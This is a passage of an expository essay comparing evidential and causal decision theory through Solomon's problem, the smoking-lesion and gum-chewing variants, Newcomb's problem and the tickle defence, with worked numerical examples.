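# Evidential Decision Theory and Solomon's Problem: Correlation, Causation and Subjunctive Dependence

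## Solomon's problem, Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Two versions have competed since the 1970s. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its performing that act. Loosely, this is the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The two theories give the same answer in most everyday choices, since an act that is a sign of a good outcome usually causes that outcome. They can give different answers when an act is a sign of something it does not help cause.

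In Solomon's problem, an act brings a benefit and causes no harm, but it is evidence of a fixed trait that does cause harm. EDT seems to imply that one should not perform the act, and most decision theorists think this is a mistake.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the story of Solomon's problem in 1978, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) retells it. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that revolts often bring down uncharismatic rulers but seldom charismatic ones. He also knows that uncharismatic rulers often send for other people's spouses, while charismatic rulers rarely do. Sending for them does not cause the revolts, however. Uncharismatic rulers fall because of their sneaky and ignoble bearing, which they have whether or not they send for anyone. Morality aside, then, Solomon gains something by sending for the woman and does not make a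 revolt more likely, though his choice is evidence that he is uncharismatic.

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, discussed below, described cases of this form before Gibbard and Harper did, but gave them no name. The best-known variant today concerns smoking. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but an inborn condition (a gene in some tellings, a lesion in others) both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum. In his version, a gene makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also likely to chew gum, which protects them a little. He made the change because people have no prior opinions about gum and abscesses, whereas they know that smoking really does cause cancer. Psychologists have found that people often answer a logical puzzle about a familiar subject from common sense and ignore the premises. Yudkowsky had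 the same complaint about Solomon's problem, since few people believe that a king who takes other men's wives runs no added risk of revolt.

### Correlation through a common cause

The conditional probability P(S | A) is the probability of S given that A is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A, which must be above zero. It measures how strongly A is evidence for S, whether or not A influences S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

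In Solomon's problem the act and the outcome correlate because a common cause produces both. One example, the smoking case, was once a real scientific hypothesis. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged his colleagues to take seriously the possibility that a bad variant of some gene promotes both smoking and lung cancer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a numerical version in *Decision*. Suppose a smoker thinks it 30% likely that he carries the bad variant. Carriers keep smoking with probability 0.9 and non-carriers with probability 0.5. Whether or not they smoke, carriers get cancer with probability 0.2 and non-carriers with probability 0.01.

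The probability that he keeps smoking and gets cancer is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 (he is a carrier) plus 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01 (he is not), which comes to 0.0575. Dividing by the probability that he keeps smoking, 0.62, gives a conditional probability of cancer of about 9.3%. The same calculation for quitting gives 2.5%. Continuing is therefore a fairly strong sign of cancer, which is nearly four times as likely if he continues as if he quits, even though cigarettes do no damage in this model.

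If the smoker learns that he carries the bad variant, his probability of cancer rises to 20%, whether he continues or quits. If he learns that he has the good variant, it is 1% either way. The gene screens off smoking from cancer. In general, X screens off A from S when A gives no further information about S to someone who already knows X. Jeffrey writes that, on Fisher's hypothesis, smoking is "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health".

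Charisma plays the same role in Solomon's case. If Solomon knew for certain whether he was charismatic, he would learn nothing more about the chance of a revolt from sending for the woman. The problem arises because he does not know, and his own act is one of the few clues he has.

### The two formulas

Both theories rank acts by expected value, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ in which probabilities they use.

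The probabilities used to evaluate an act should be allowed to vary with the act, and a textbook example shows why the plain probability of each state of the world is not enough. In Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, studying would only make her miss some fun. Not studying therefore dominates studying, meaning that it is better in every state. The argument is bad because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With values of 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

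EDT makes this repair with conditional probabilities. Writing V(A, S) for the value of doing A when the state of the world is S, the expected value of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A, S)

where the sum runs over all the possible states. The rule goes back to Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, and Armendt states it in nearly the same form, with the act's possible consequences in place of states. One attraction is economy. An evidential theorist needs only the agent's degrees of belief and values, and can leave the notoriously slippery notion of causation out of the theory altogether.

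A causal theorist thinks that the repair worked for the student only because studying causes passing. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to David Lewis, that the weight should be the probability of a subjunctive conditional, a sentence of the form "if I were to do A, S would happen". Gibbard and Harper worked the idea out in their 1978 paper. With A □→ S as shorthand for that sentence, the formula becomes

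U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A, S)

They called the first quantity "value" and the second "utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, value measures how welcome the news of the act would be, while utility measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

The difference between the two weights is easy to miss, since English marks it only by the mood of the verb. Harper, in a later chapter on Gibbard's work, illustrates it with a well-known pair of sentences. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did", because they know that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a much bolder claim about what was happening in Dallas. Conditional probability corresponds to the first kind of sentence, and CDT's weight to the second. In the smoking case, suppose that the cancer-causing condition alone determines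 whether the agent gets cancer. If the agent has the condition, then "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" and "if I were not to smoke, I would get cancer" are both true. If the agent doesn't have it, both are false. The two sentences therefore have the same probability, so the risk of cancer doesn't affect the comparison between the acts.

CDT has several other formulations. Sentences about what would happen can lack a clear truth value, so Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided them. For example, nobody can say whether a coin that was never tossed would have landed heads. Skyrms had the agent list the possible arrangements of everything outside its influence, work out how good the act would be under each, and average the results, weighted by the unconditional probability of each arrangement. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the notation of the computer scientist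 Judea Pearl, in which P(S | do(A)) replaces P(S | A). Here do(A) is an intervention that sets A from outside, so that A no longer carries information about its usual causes. The choice of version does not matter for the cases in this section, because all of them replace P(S | A) with P(S) whenever the act has no influence on the state.

Schwarz gives a small model of the smoking case in which the two formulas give opposite answers. An agent values smoking without cancer at 1, abstaining without cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −9 and abstaining with cancer at −10, so smoking adds one unit of value with or without cancer. The agent is sure that a gene accounts for the whole correlation, and puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The EDT formula gives smoking a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining a value of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2,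 so the agent should abstain. The CDT formula uses the same probability of cancer, p, for both acts. It gives smoking a value of 1 − 10p and abstaining a value of −10p, so smoking is better by one unit for every p.

Schwarz points out an awkward consequence of EDT. Tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. An evidential reasoner with these numbers would quit anyway, and would not care whether cigarettes cause cancer or only indicate it.

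### Newcomb's problem

If Solomon's problem were the only hard case, CDT would easily beat EDT. Newcomb's problem, which is older, keeps EDT in contention. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton.

In the usual modern telling, an agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone, and has left it empty if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has gone away and the contents will not change. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this. (Nozick gave no percentage. His reader was to have "enormous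 confidence" in the predictor.)

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If value is measured in dollars, the EDT formula gives taking one box an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the evidential agent's one-boxing at one point, but give the correct $990,000 a little later.) If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, EDT favors taking one box whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

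The predictor's accuracy is irrelevant under the CDT formula because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. The probability that the box is full is therefore the same number p for either choice. Taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a causal agent takes both.

Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to unanswerable. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would want the agent to take both, and an agent who knows what a fully informed friend would advise seems to have no reason to do anything else. Schwarz reports that two-boxers explain the one-boxers' winnings by a comparison with air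 travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes the predictor gave them, and each still gave up $1,000 by leaving the other box.

Nozick noted that people divide almost evenly over the problem and that many on each side think the other half is "just being silly". Professional philosophers were still split fifty years later. In a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0% of them favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

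### One box and the gum

Gibbard and Harper remarked in passing that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", which seems right on either standard formula. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match exact with a version of the smoking case in which smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. The lesion corresponds to a disposition to take both boxes, cancer to the empty box, and smoking to taking both boxes, so the two problems have the same table of probabilities. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, refraining has an evidential value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000.

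Causal theorists use the match to argue that taking one box is the same mistake as giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a lesion, which they consider clearly foolish, only with a larger prize. Nozick took both boxes but did not think this argument settled the matter. He asked people who would take one box but choose the attractive act in Solomon-type cases to explain the difference. He also warned against forcing a verdict on an unclear case by comparing it to a clear one. If the two cases are alike, someone still has to explain why only one seems obvious.

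Many people are in the position Nozick was addressing. They want both the million and the gum, which is not a confused thing to want given the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that among agents who face both problems repeatedly, those who take one box and also smoke will have the highest average winnings. They argue that a predictor depends on the agent's reasoning in a way that a lesion does not, but neither standard formula captures that distinction. An agent who follows EDT takes one box but has to forgo the gum, while an agent who follows CDT chews the gum but has to take both boxes.

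## The causal theorists' diagnosis: learning of an act and performing it

Causal theorists say that EDT goes wrong over the gum because it has the agent treat its own decision like news about a stranger. Anyone who learns that a stranger chews gum should raise their estimate of the stranger's risk, because chewers tend to carry the gene. But the agent is deciding whether to chew, and its genes were fixed long before the decision.

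### The gum case in numbers

Yudkowsky tells the story through two medical studies. In the first, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The second identifies the gene and breaks down the deaths by whether people carried it.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

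Gum lowers the risk in both rows, by ten percentage points for carriers and three for everyone else. There is also a mechanism, because in a test tube the saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. The researchers suspect that natural selection gave carriers a taste for gum because they needed the protection.

The headline rates cannot be right if the table is. The death rate among all chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, so it can't reach 90%, and the rate among abstainers has to lie between 11% and 99%, so it can't be as low as 10%. Nothing in the argument turns on this slip, but a calculation needs consistent figures. Suppose, then, that half the population carries the gene, and that carriers make up 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers. It follows that half the population chews. In a population of 20,000, the deaths fall like this:

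| | People | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chewers with the gene | 9,500 | 8,455 |
| Chewers without it | 500 | 40 |
| Abstainers with the gene | 500 | 495 |
| Abstainers without it | 9,500 | 1,045 |

So 8,495 of the 10,000 chewers die, and 1,540 of the 10,000 abstainers. As conditional probabilities:

P(die | chew) = 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.8495

P(die | abstain) = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.154

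An agent who uses these figures and cares only about survival will abstain under EDT, and it won't be a close call.

Now suppose that the whole population took up gum. There would still be 10,000 carriers, of whom 8,900 would die, and 10,000 non-carriers, of whom 800 would die. If everybody gave gum up, the figures would be 9,900 and 1,100. These are the risks under intervention:

P(die | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

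P(die | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

As things stand, 10,035 of the 20,000 die. If they all gave up gum, 965 more would die, even though giving it up appears to cut a chewer's risk of death from 85% to 15%.

Both calculations use the four death rates in Yudkowsky's table and differ only in how they weight the two rows. The causal calculation gives the gene a probability of 0.5 throughout, while the evidential one gives it 0.95 when evaluating chewing and 0.05 when evaluating abstaining. According to the causal theorist, this change in weights is the mistake. EDT in effect compares a probable carrier who chews with a probable non-carrier who abstains, so chewing looks worse by 69.6 percentage points. The gum itself contributes −6.5 points to that gap, and the change in weights contributes 76.1.

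Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that isolates this step. They divide the facts that matter into those the act can influence, C, and those it cannot, K. With u for the value of the final outcome, the formulas are

EDT: Σ P(K | A) Σ P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

where the outer sum runs over K and the inner one over C. In the gum case, K is whether the agent has the gene and C is whether the abscesses kill it. Both theories let the act change the probability of C. They disagree only about whether it should also change the weight on K.

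### Choosing as an intervention

Causal diagrams show the same point. In the gum case, arrows run from the gene to chewing, from the gene to abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses. Someone who observes a person chewing can reason backwards from the chewing to the gene, and from there to the abscesses. An intervention deletes the arrow from the gene to chewing and sets chewing directly, so the only remaining link between chewing and abscesses is the gum's protective effect.

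A controlled trial does this physically. If researchers assigned people to chew or abstain by tossing a coin, about half of each group would carry the gene, and the death rates would be about 48.5% for chewers and 55% for abstainers. Participants could learn nothing about their genes from being in the gum group, because they were assigned to it at random.

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, applied this machinery to decision theory and concluded that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists was misplaced. On their account, evidential theorists condition on the event that the agent chews, while causal theorists condition on an action that brings this event about. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, explains that the single rule of maximizing conditional expected utility then gives CDT's advice to an agent who sees herself as intervening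 and EDT's advice to one who doesn't. Glymour and Meek took no stand on whether an agent should see herself as intervening. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up their suggestion that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions and extends it to agents who deal with crystal balls or time travelers.

Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* argues against settling the matter by treating a free choice as an intervention. In the technical sense, an intervention is a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model, and such a cause may not exist. If the gene and the agent's upbringing together fully determine whether it chews, there is no intervention, yet the agent still has a decision to make. Robots also make decisions, though hardly anyone thinks they have that sort of freedom. Random electrical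 fluctuations in the muscles would qualify as interventions, but the agent doesn't control them, so it has no reason to evaluate its options by supposing that they occur.

Schwarz also gives a numerical example of a difficulty he credits to Stern. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two hypotheses about the chances. On one, the intervention and the disease each have a 90% chance, and on the other, each has a 10% chance. The two events are independent on both hypotheses. If the agent supposes that the intervention occurs, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and the probability of disease rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So even an intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect, and an agent who acted on that evidence would face EDT's original problem again.

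His remedy is to weight each causal hypothesis by its unconditional probability, as Lewis and Skyrms had done by the early 1980s. This makes the interventions unnecessary. In the gum case, it means listing "carrier" and "non-carrier", keeping each at 0.5, and reading the death rates off the table. The result is again 48.5% and 55%, with no assumption about free will. I think this is the better way to state the causal theorist's case, because it requires only that the act not change the weights.

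### The dominance argument

Another argument for chewing doesn't require probabilities for the gene. Gum improves the agent's chances of survival whether or not it has the gene, so the agent should chew.

The student who decided not to study used an argument of the same form, so the form alone proves little. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give another example of such an argument failing. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether or not the windshield is smashed, she would rather keep her $10. Not paying is therefore better in both states, but she should obviously pay, because her payment determines whether the windshield is smashed and a new one costs $1,000.

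Spencer and Wells therefore state a narrower principle, causal dominance. It applies only when the agent knows that it has no influence over which state obtains. The moviegoer has influence over her windshield, so the principle doesn't tell her to keep her money. The gum-chewer has no influence over its genes, so the principle does apply, and it forbids abstaining. (It would not apply if the agent divided the possibilities into "I die of an abscess" and "I don't", because gum affects which of those is true.)

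Spencer and Wells think that even causal dominance is false, despite its appeal. In one of their examples, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or $50 in each if it expected the agent to take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so at least one has a causal expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never permits taking the envelope. But an agent who chooses either box can be fairly sure that it is empty. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the $40, and they adapt the case into a counterexample to causal dominance.

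They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their replacement argument is based on the actual value of each option, which is the value of what would happen if the agent chose it. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows which option has the higher actual value, but not what either is worth. An agent facing the Frustrater doesn't know which option has the highest actual value. The gum case is closer to Newcomb's problem, since the agent knows that gum offers the better chance of survival whichever row of the table the agent belongs to. A doctor who had seen the agent's genetic test would recommend gum without needing to reveal the result.

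### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis accused EDT of irrationally "managing the news" and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". In the gum case, the agent gives up a real improvement in its chances in exchange for more favorable evidence about a gene it cannot change. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, questions the point of this, since an agent that cares about whether it gets the disease, and not about whether it knows, gains nothing by suppressing the evidence.

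As Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has pointed out that an evidential agent would not take a pill to make itself believe that everything is fine. Taking the pill is no evidence that everything *is* fine. An evidential agent wants the good state to be real, and it picks acts that indicate good states. Lewis objects that it does this even when the act does nothing to bring those states about.

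An agent who follows this policy will sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Schwarz's textbook has an exercise on this and credits the point to Skyrms. Suppose that the demon in Newcomb's problem offers to reveal what is in the opaque box. An evidential agent who knew the contents would take both boxes, whether or not the opaque box was empty. A good predictor would have foreseen this and probably left it empty. If the demon is right 95% of the time, the agent expects about £51,000 from looking and £950,000 from not looking, so it would pay £500 to stop the demon from revealing the contents. Isaacs and Levinstein find a similar case less damning than it first appears. The agent is paying to stop its later self from making a choice that it now regards as bad, as many sensible people do.

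They agree with Lewis's charge but think that Newcomb's problem, the case he relied on, doesn't support it. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer to that problem, and taking one box doesn't show that an agent is choosing acts for the news they bring, because other theories recommend it for different reasons. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, and it counts the prediction among the things that depend on that output. Its formula is the same as causal decision theory's, except that it holds different facts fixed. Cohesive decision theory has the agent do whatever it would have wanted, at the start of its life, to bind itself to do.

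They wanted a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice and the rival theories don't. In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free their captive, John, and if tails, they will torture him. While he waits, John sees one flash of light in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

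John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails.

The exact figures depend on how John should reason about not knowing which round he is in, which is disputed. On one minority view, learning about one's own position in time can't change one's beliefs about what the world is like. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so EDT gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin, which makes one flash bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. If he doesn't pay, a dim red light, for example, appears with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. If he pays, the probabilities rise to 0.945 and 0.145. Since the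 first coin was fair, the chance of torture given that he sees this light is 90% if he doesn't pay and 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 86.7%, if he does. John cares much more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he pays.

The payment doesn't affect the coin. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they end up a dollar or two poorer. In Newcomb's problem, evidentialists like to ask causal theorists why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. Here causal theorists can ask evidentialists the same question. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who subscribes to a warning service and pays extra for false alarms, so that each warning will be less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend the extra fee in advance, since it doesn't change the number of headaches. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had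 paid for false alarms in the past. John can't tell whether his payment lies in the past, so he pays now to get evidence that he paid then.

The example seems to me to succeed against the formula, but it is less clear how much it adds to the case of the gum. The coin doesn't incline John to pay in the way that a gene inclines people to chew, so this isn't a version of Solomon's problem. An evidentialist could accept the example and still deny that EDT forbids the gum. The tickle defence, for example, holds that an agent's awareness of its own desires would remove the correlation between chewing and the gene. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that such awareness couldn't help John, because what matters in his case is what he actually chooses.

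### Pruss's ice cream

Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, gives an even simpler version of Solomon's problem. A gene causes a horrible death later in life and makes its carriers very likely to choose ice cream flavor A over flavor B. People without the gene usually choose B. Under EDT, an agent should always choose B, however much better A tastes. Pruss calls this silly, since the choice has no effect on the gene.

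He is less comfortable with CDT in a slightly different version of the story, where the agent doesn't know which flavor it will like and will only ever taste one of them. Carriers enjoy A and dislike B, non-carriers do the reverse, and all the pleasures and displeasures are equally strong. The agent has a 75% chance of carrying the gene. If a pleasure counts as 1 and a displeasure as −1, A has a causal expected value of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and B has one of −0.5, so CDT requires A. EDT still favors B, to avoid the bad news about the gene.

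Pruss thinks that either flavor is fine. An agent who picks A will conclude that it probably has the gene and will therefore probably enjoy A, so it will be glad of its choice before tasting the ice cream. An agent who picks B can reason the same way about B. Pruss therefore proposes a third rule, under which an option is permissible if CDT would permit it once the agent has updated its beliefs on choosing that option, and required if no alternative is permissible. The rule agrees with CDT about the first ice cream case and allows either flavor in the second. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, it recommends taking both boxes. Pruss admits that the rule sometimes permits no option, which he finds weird.

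The rule also requires the agent to chew the gum. An agent who supposes that it will chew should think itself 95% likely to be a carrier. Its risk is then 85% if it chews and 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 94.6% if it abstains, so chewing is permissible. An agent who supposes that it will abstain should think itself only 5% likely to be a carrier. Its risk is then 15.4% if it abstains and 0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.1% if it chews, so abstaining is not permissible.

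This is helpful because Pruss lets the agent learn from its own choice, as EDT does. The 85% and 15.4% are the evidential figures from before. But EDT compares them with each other, while Pruss compares each with what the *same* agent would face if it did otherwise.

The second ice cream case also suggests that causal theorists may have been too quick to dismiss all news of this kind. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news an act can give about matters outside the agent's control: that the agent lives in a good world, and that the act is in a position to make the world better. Gallow holds that the first kind is not a reason to perform an act. Giving up gum gives only the first kind, because abstaining helps neither carriers nor anyone else. Choosing flavor A gives bad news of the first kind, about the gene, and good news of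 the second, about the taste.

### Why the causal theorist takes both boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1981, reprinted from 1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Solomon's charisma and the contents of the opaque box would be the same whatever the agent did.

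This is why they think the two problems have the same structure. In each, an earlier state matters greatly to the agent, the agent's act is evidence about that state but can't change it, and one act is better than the other whatever the state is. The evidence comes from a bearing or a gene in one case and from a predictor's opinion in the other, but for a causal theorist that difference affects only P(S | A), which the calculation doesn't use. The strength of the correlation also affects only P(S | A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theorist Howard Sobel argued that even a predictor who was certain to be right wouldn't change the problem's character.

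The causal diagram for Newcomb's problem has the agent's disposition as a common cause of the prediction and the choice. An intervention on the choice cuts it off from the disposition, and so from the money. If the agent starts out thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figures line up with those for the gum:

| | Conditional on the act | Under intervention |
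| --- | --- | --- |
| Chew gum | 85% die | 48.5% die |
| Don't chew gum | 15% die | 55% die |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |

A causal theorist who wants the right-hand column for the gum can hardly ask for the left-hand column when the boxes come out.

Causal theorists can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor would benefit from committing to one-boxing beforehand, while they can still influence the prediction. Yudkowsky thinks this separates Newcomb's Problem from Solomon's, since nobody would gain by committing in advance to avoid gum. The causal theorist replies that Newcomb's Problem, as stated, begins after the prediction, when it is too late to influence it.

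The same reasoning applies to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. In Schwarz's textbook, a prisoner is 80% confident that the other will choose as he does. Conditional on silence, he expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and conditional on confessing, he expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, so EDT favors silence. CDT favors confessing, because his choice doesn't influence the other prisoner's and confessing shortens his own sentence whatever the other does.

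### The evidentialist's retort

An evidentialist can object that the dominance argument takes the causal theory for granted. Everyone agrees that the student argued badly, roughly because the states in her table, passing and failing, were not independent of her acts. But "independent" can mean causally or probabilistically independent. The gum table is fine in the causal sense, since chewing doesn't influence the gene. Probabilistic independence requires that P(S | A) = P(S), and the gene has a probability of 0.95 given one act and 0.05 given the other, so in that sense the gum table has the same defect as the student's. As Schwarz's textbook puts it, each camp accuses the other of the student's mistake.

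Causal dominance avoids the bad advice about the extortionist by building in the causal meaning. This makes it a reasonable principle for anyone who already thinks an agent should hold fixed whatever it can't influence, but EDT denies that. Isaacs and Levinstein, who are critics of EDT, describe its side fairly. On this view, someone who wants to know how well off they would be after doing A should look only at the possible worlds in which they do A. The probability of the gene in those worlds is P(gene | A), and it isn't obviously irrational to use it.

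*Two-boxing is irrational* challenges Gibbard and Harper using the subjunctive conditional, on which their own argument relies. Given what he believes about the predictor, an agent who hasn't yet decided how many boxes to take has very good reason to assert "If I were to two-box, I would only get $1,000". It would be bizarre for him to assert that he would get $1,001,000. So he can reasonably say that he would get more by taking one box, while knowing that he would then be leaving $1,000 in the other. Gibbard and Harper hold the contents of the box fixed when they evaluate such sentences, whereas the undecided agent lets the contents vary with the act he is imagining. English seems to allow both readings, so pointing to what "would" happen can't settle which one should guide a decision.

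The retort succeeds against the claim that dominance is a proof, but I think it gives less support to EDT's advice about the gum. In Newcomb's problem, "If I were to take one box, I would get a million" seems somewhat plausible even to people who end up rejecting it, whereas "If I were to stop chewing gum, I would turn out not to have the gene" has very little plausibility. An evidentialist could accept the second sentence for the sake of consistency and go without gum. Most of EDT's defenders have instead argued that a realistic agent would never have the 95% and the 5% as its own probabilities.

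## The reply that self-knowledge removes the correlation

The best-known argument that EDT permits chewing the gum is the tickle defence. If the gene makes people chew, it presumably does so by making them want gum, and an agent deciding whether to chew can notice whether it wants some. That craving, the "tickle", is evidence that the agent has the gene. Once the agent has taken the craving into account, chewing provides no further evidence about the gene, so the agent may as well chew and get the protection.

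The argument assumes that the gene influences a deliberating agent's choice only through the agent's desires and beliefs, and that the agent knows what they are. If both assumptions are true, the agent learns nothing more about the gene from its choice.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the steps in symbols. Write T for a full description of the agent's desires and beliefs, and G for the gene. By the first premise, carriers and non-carriers with the same T are equally likely to chew:

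P(chew | T and G) = P(chew | T and not G)

By the second premise the agent is certain of T, so T can drop out of the formula, leaving P(chew | G) = P(chew | not G). Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If the gene makes no difference to the probability of chewing, then chewing makes no difference to the probability of the gene:

P(G | chew) = P(G | abstain)

So T screens off the act from the gene. The EDT formula then gives the gene the same weight for both acts, as the CDT formula does, so the two theories agree.

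### How much the craving has to explain

In the gum example, 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carried the gene. Suppose that a craving accounts for this difference. An agent who feels the craving should be 95% confident that it has the gene, whatever it then does, and an agent who doesn't feel it should be 5% confident. The four death rates from the gum table then give these risks:

| | Chance of the gene | Risk if it chews | Risk if it abstains |
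| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with the craving | 95% | 85.0% | 94.6% |
| Agent without the craving | 5% | 12.1% | 15.4% |

Both agents should chew under EDT. Pruss's rule made the same comparisons, but only by departing from EDT. Here the ordinary EDT formula is enough, because the agent's probability of having the gene no longer changes with the act.

The reply works only if the craving explains most of the correlation, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose abstaining still lowers the agent's probability of having the gene, perhaps because it suggests that the craving was weaker than it felt. If that probability falls to g, the risk of death is 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g), or 0.11 + 0.88g. This is below the chewer's 85% risk whenever g is below about 84%. So if abstaining lowered the probability of the gene from 95% to 80%, EDT would recommend abstaining.

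The margin is even narrower for the agent without the craving. If it abstains, its probability of having the gene stays at 5% and its risk of death is 15.4%. If chewing raised the probability of the gene above about 9%, chewing would be riskier than abstaining, and EDT would again forbid the gum. The margins are this narrow because the gene affects the risk of death much more than the gum does. Among chewers, carrying the gene adds 81 percentage points to that risk.

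### Why the gene should work through desire

Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, accepted the first premise on the general assumption that a common cause leads a rational person to act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best on a rational evaluation (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*).

A gene might instead change the rule people use to evaluate their options. Eells thought this could not happen to rational people, because rationality already fixes which rule they use. Given the same beliefs and desires, they would reach the same verdict with or without the gene. He also thought an agent should expect its training and its other genes to shape its rationality far more than any single common cause could.

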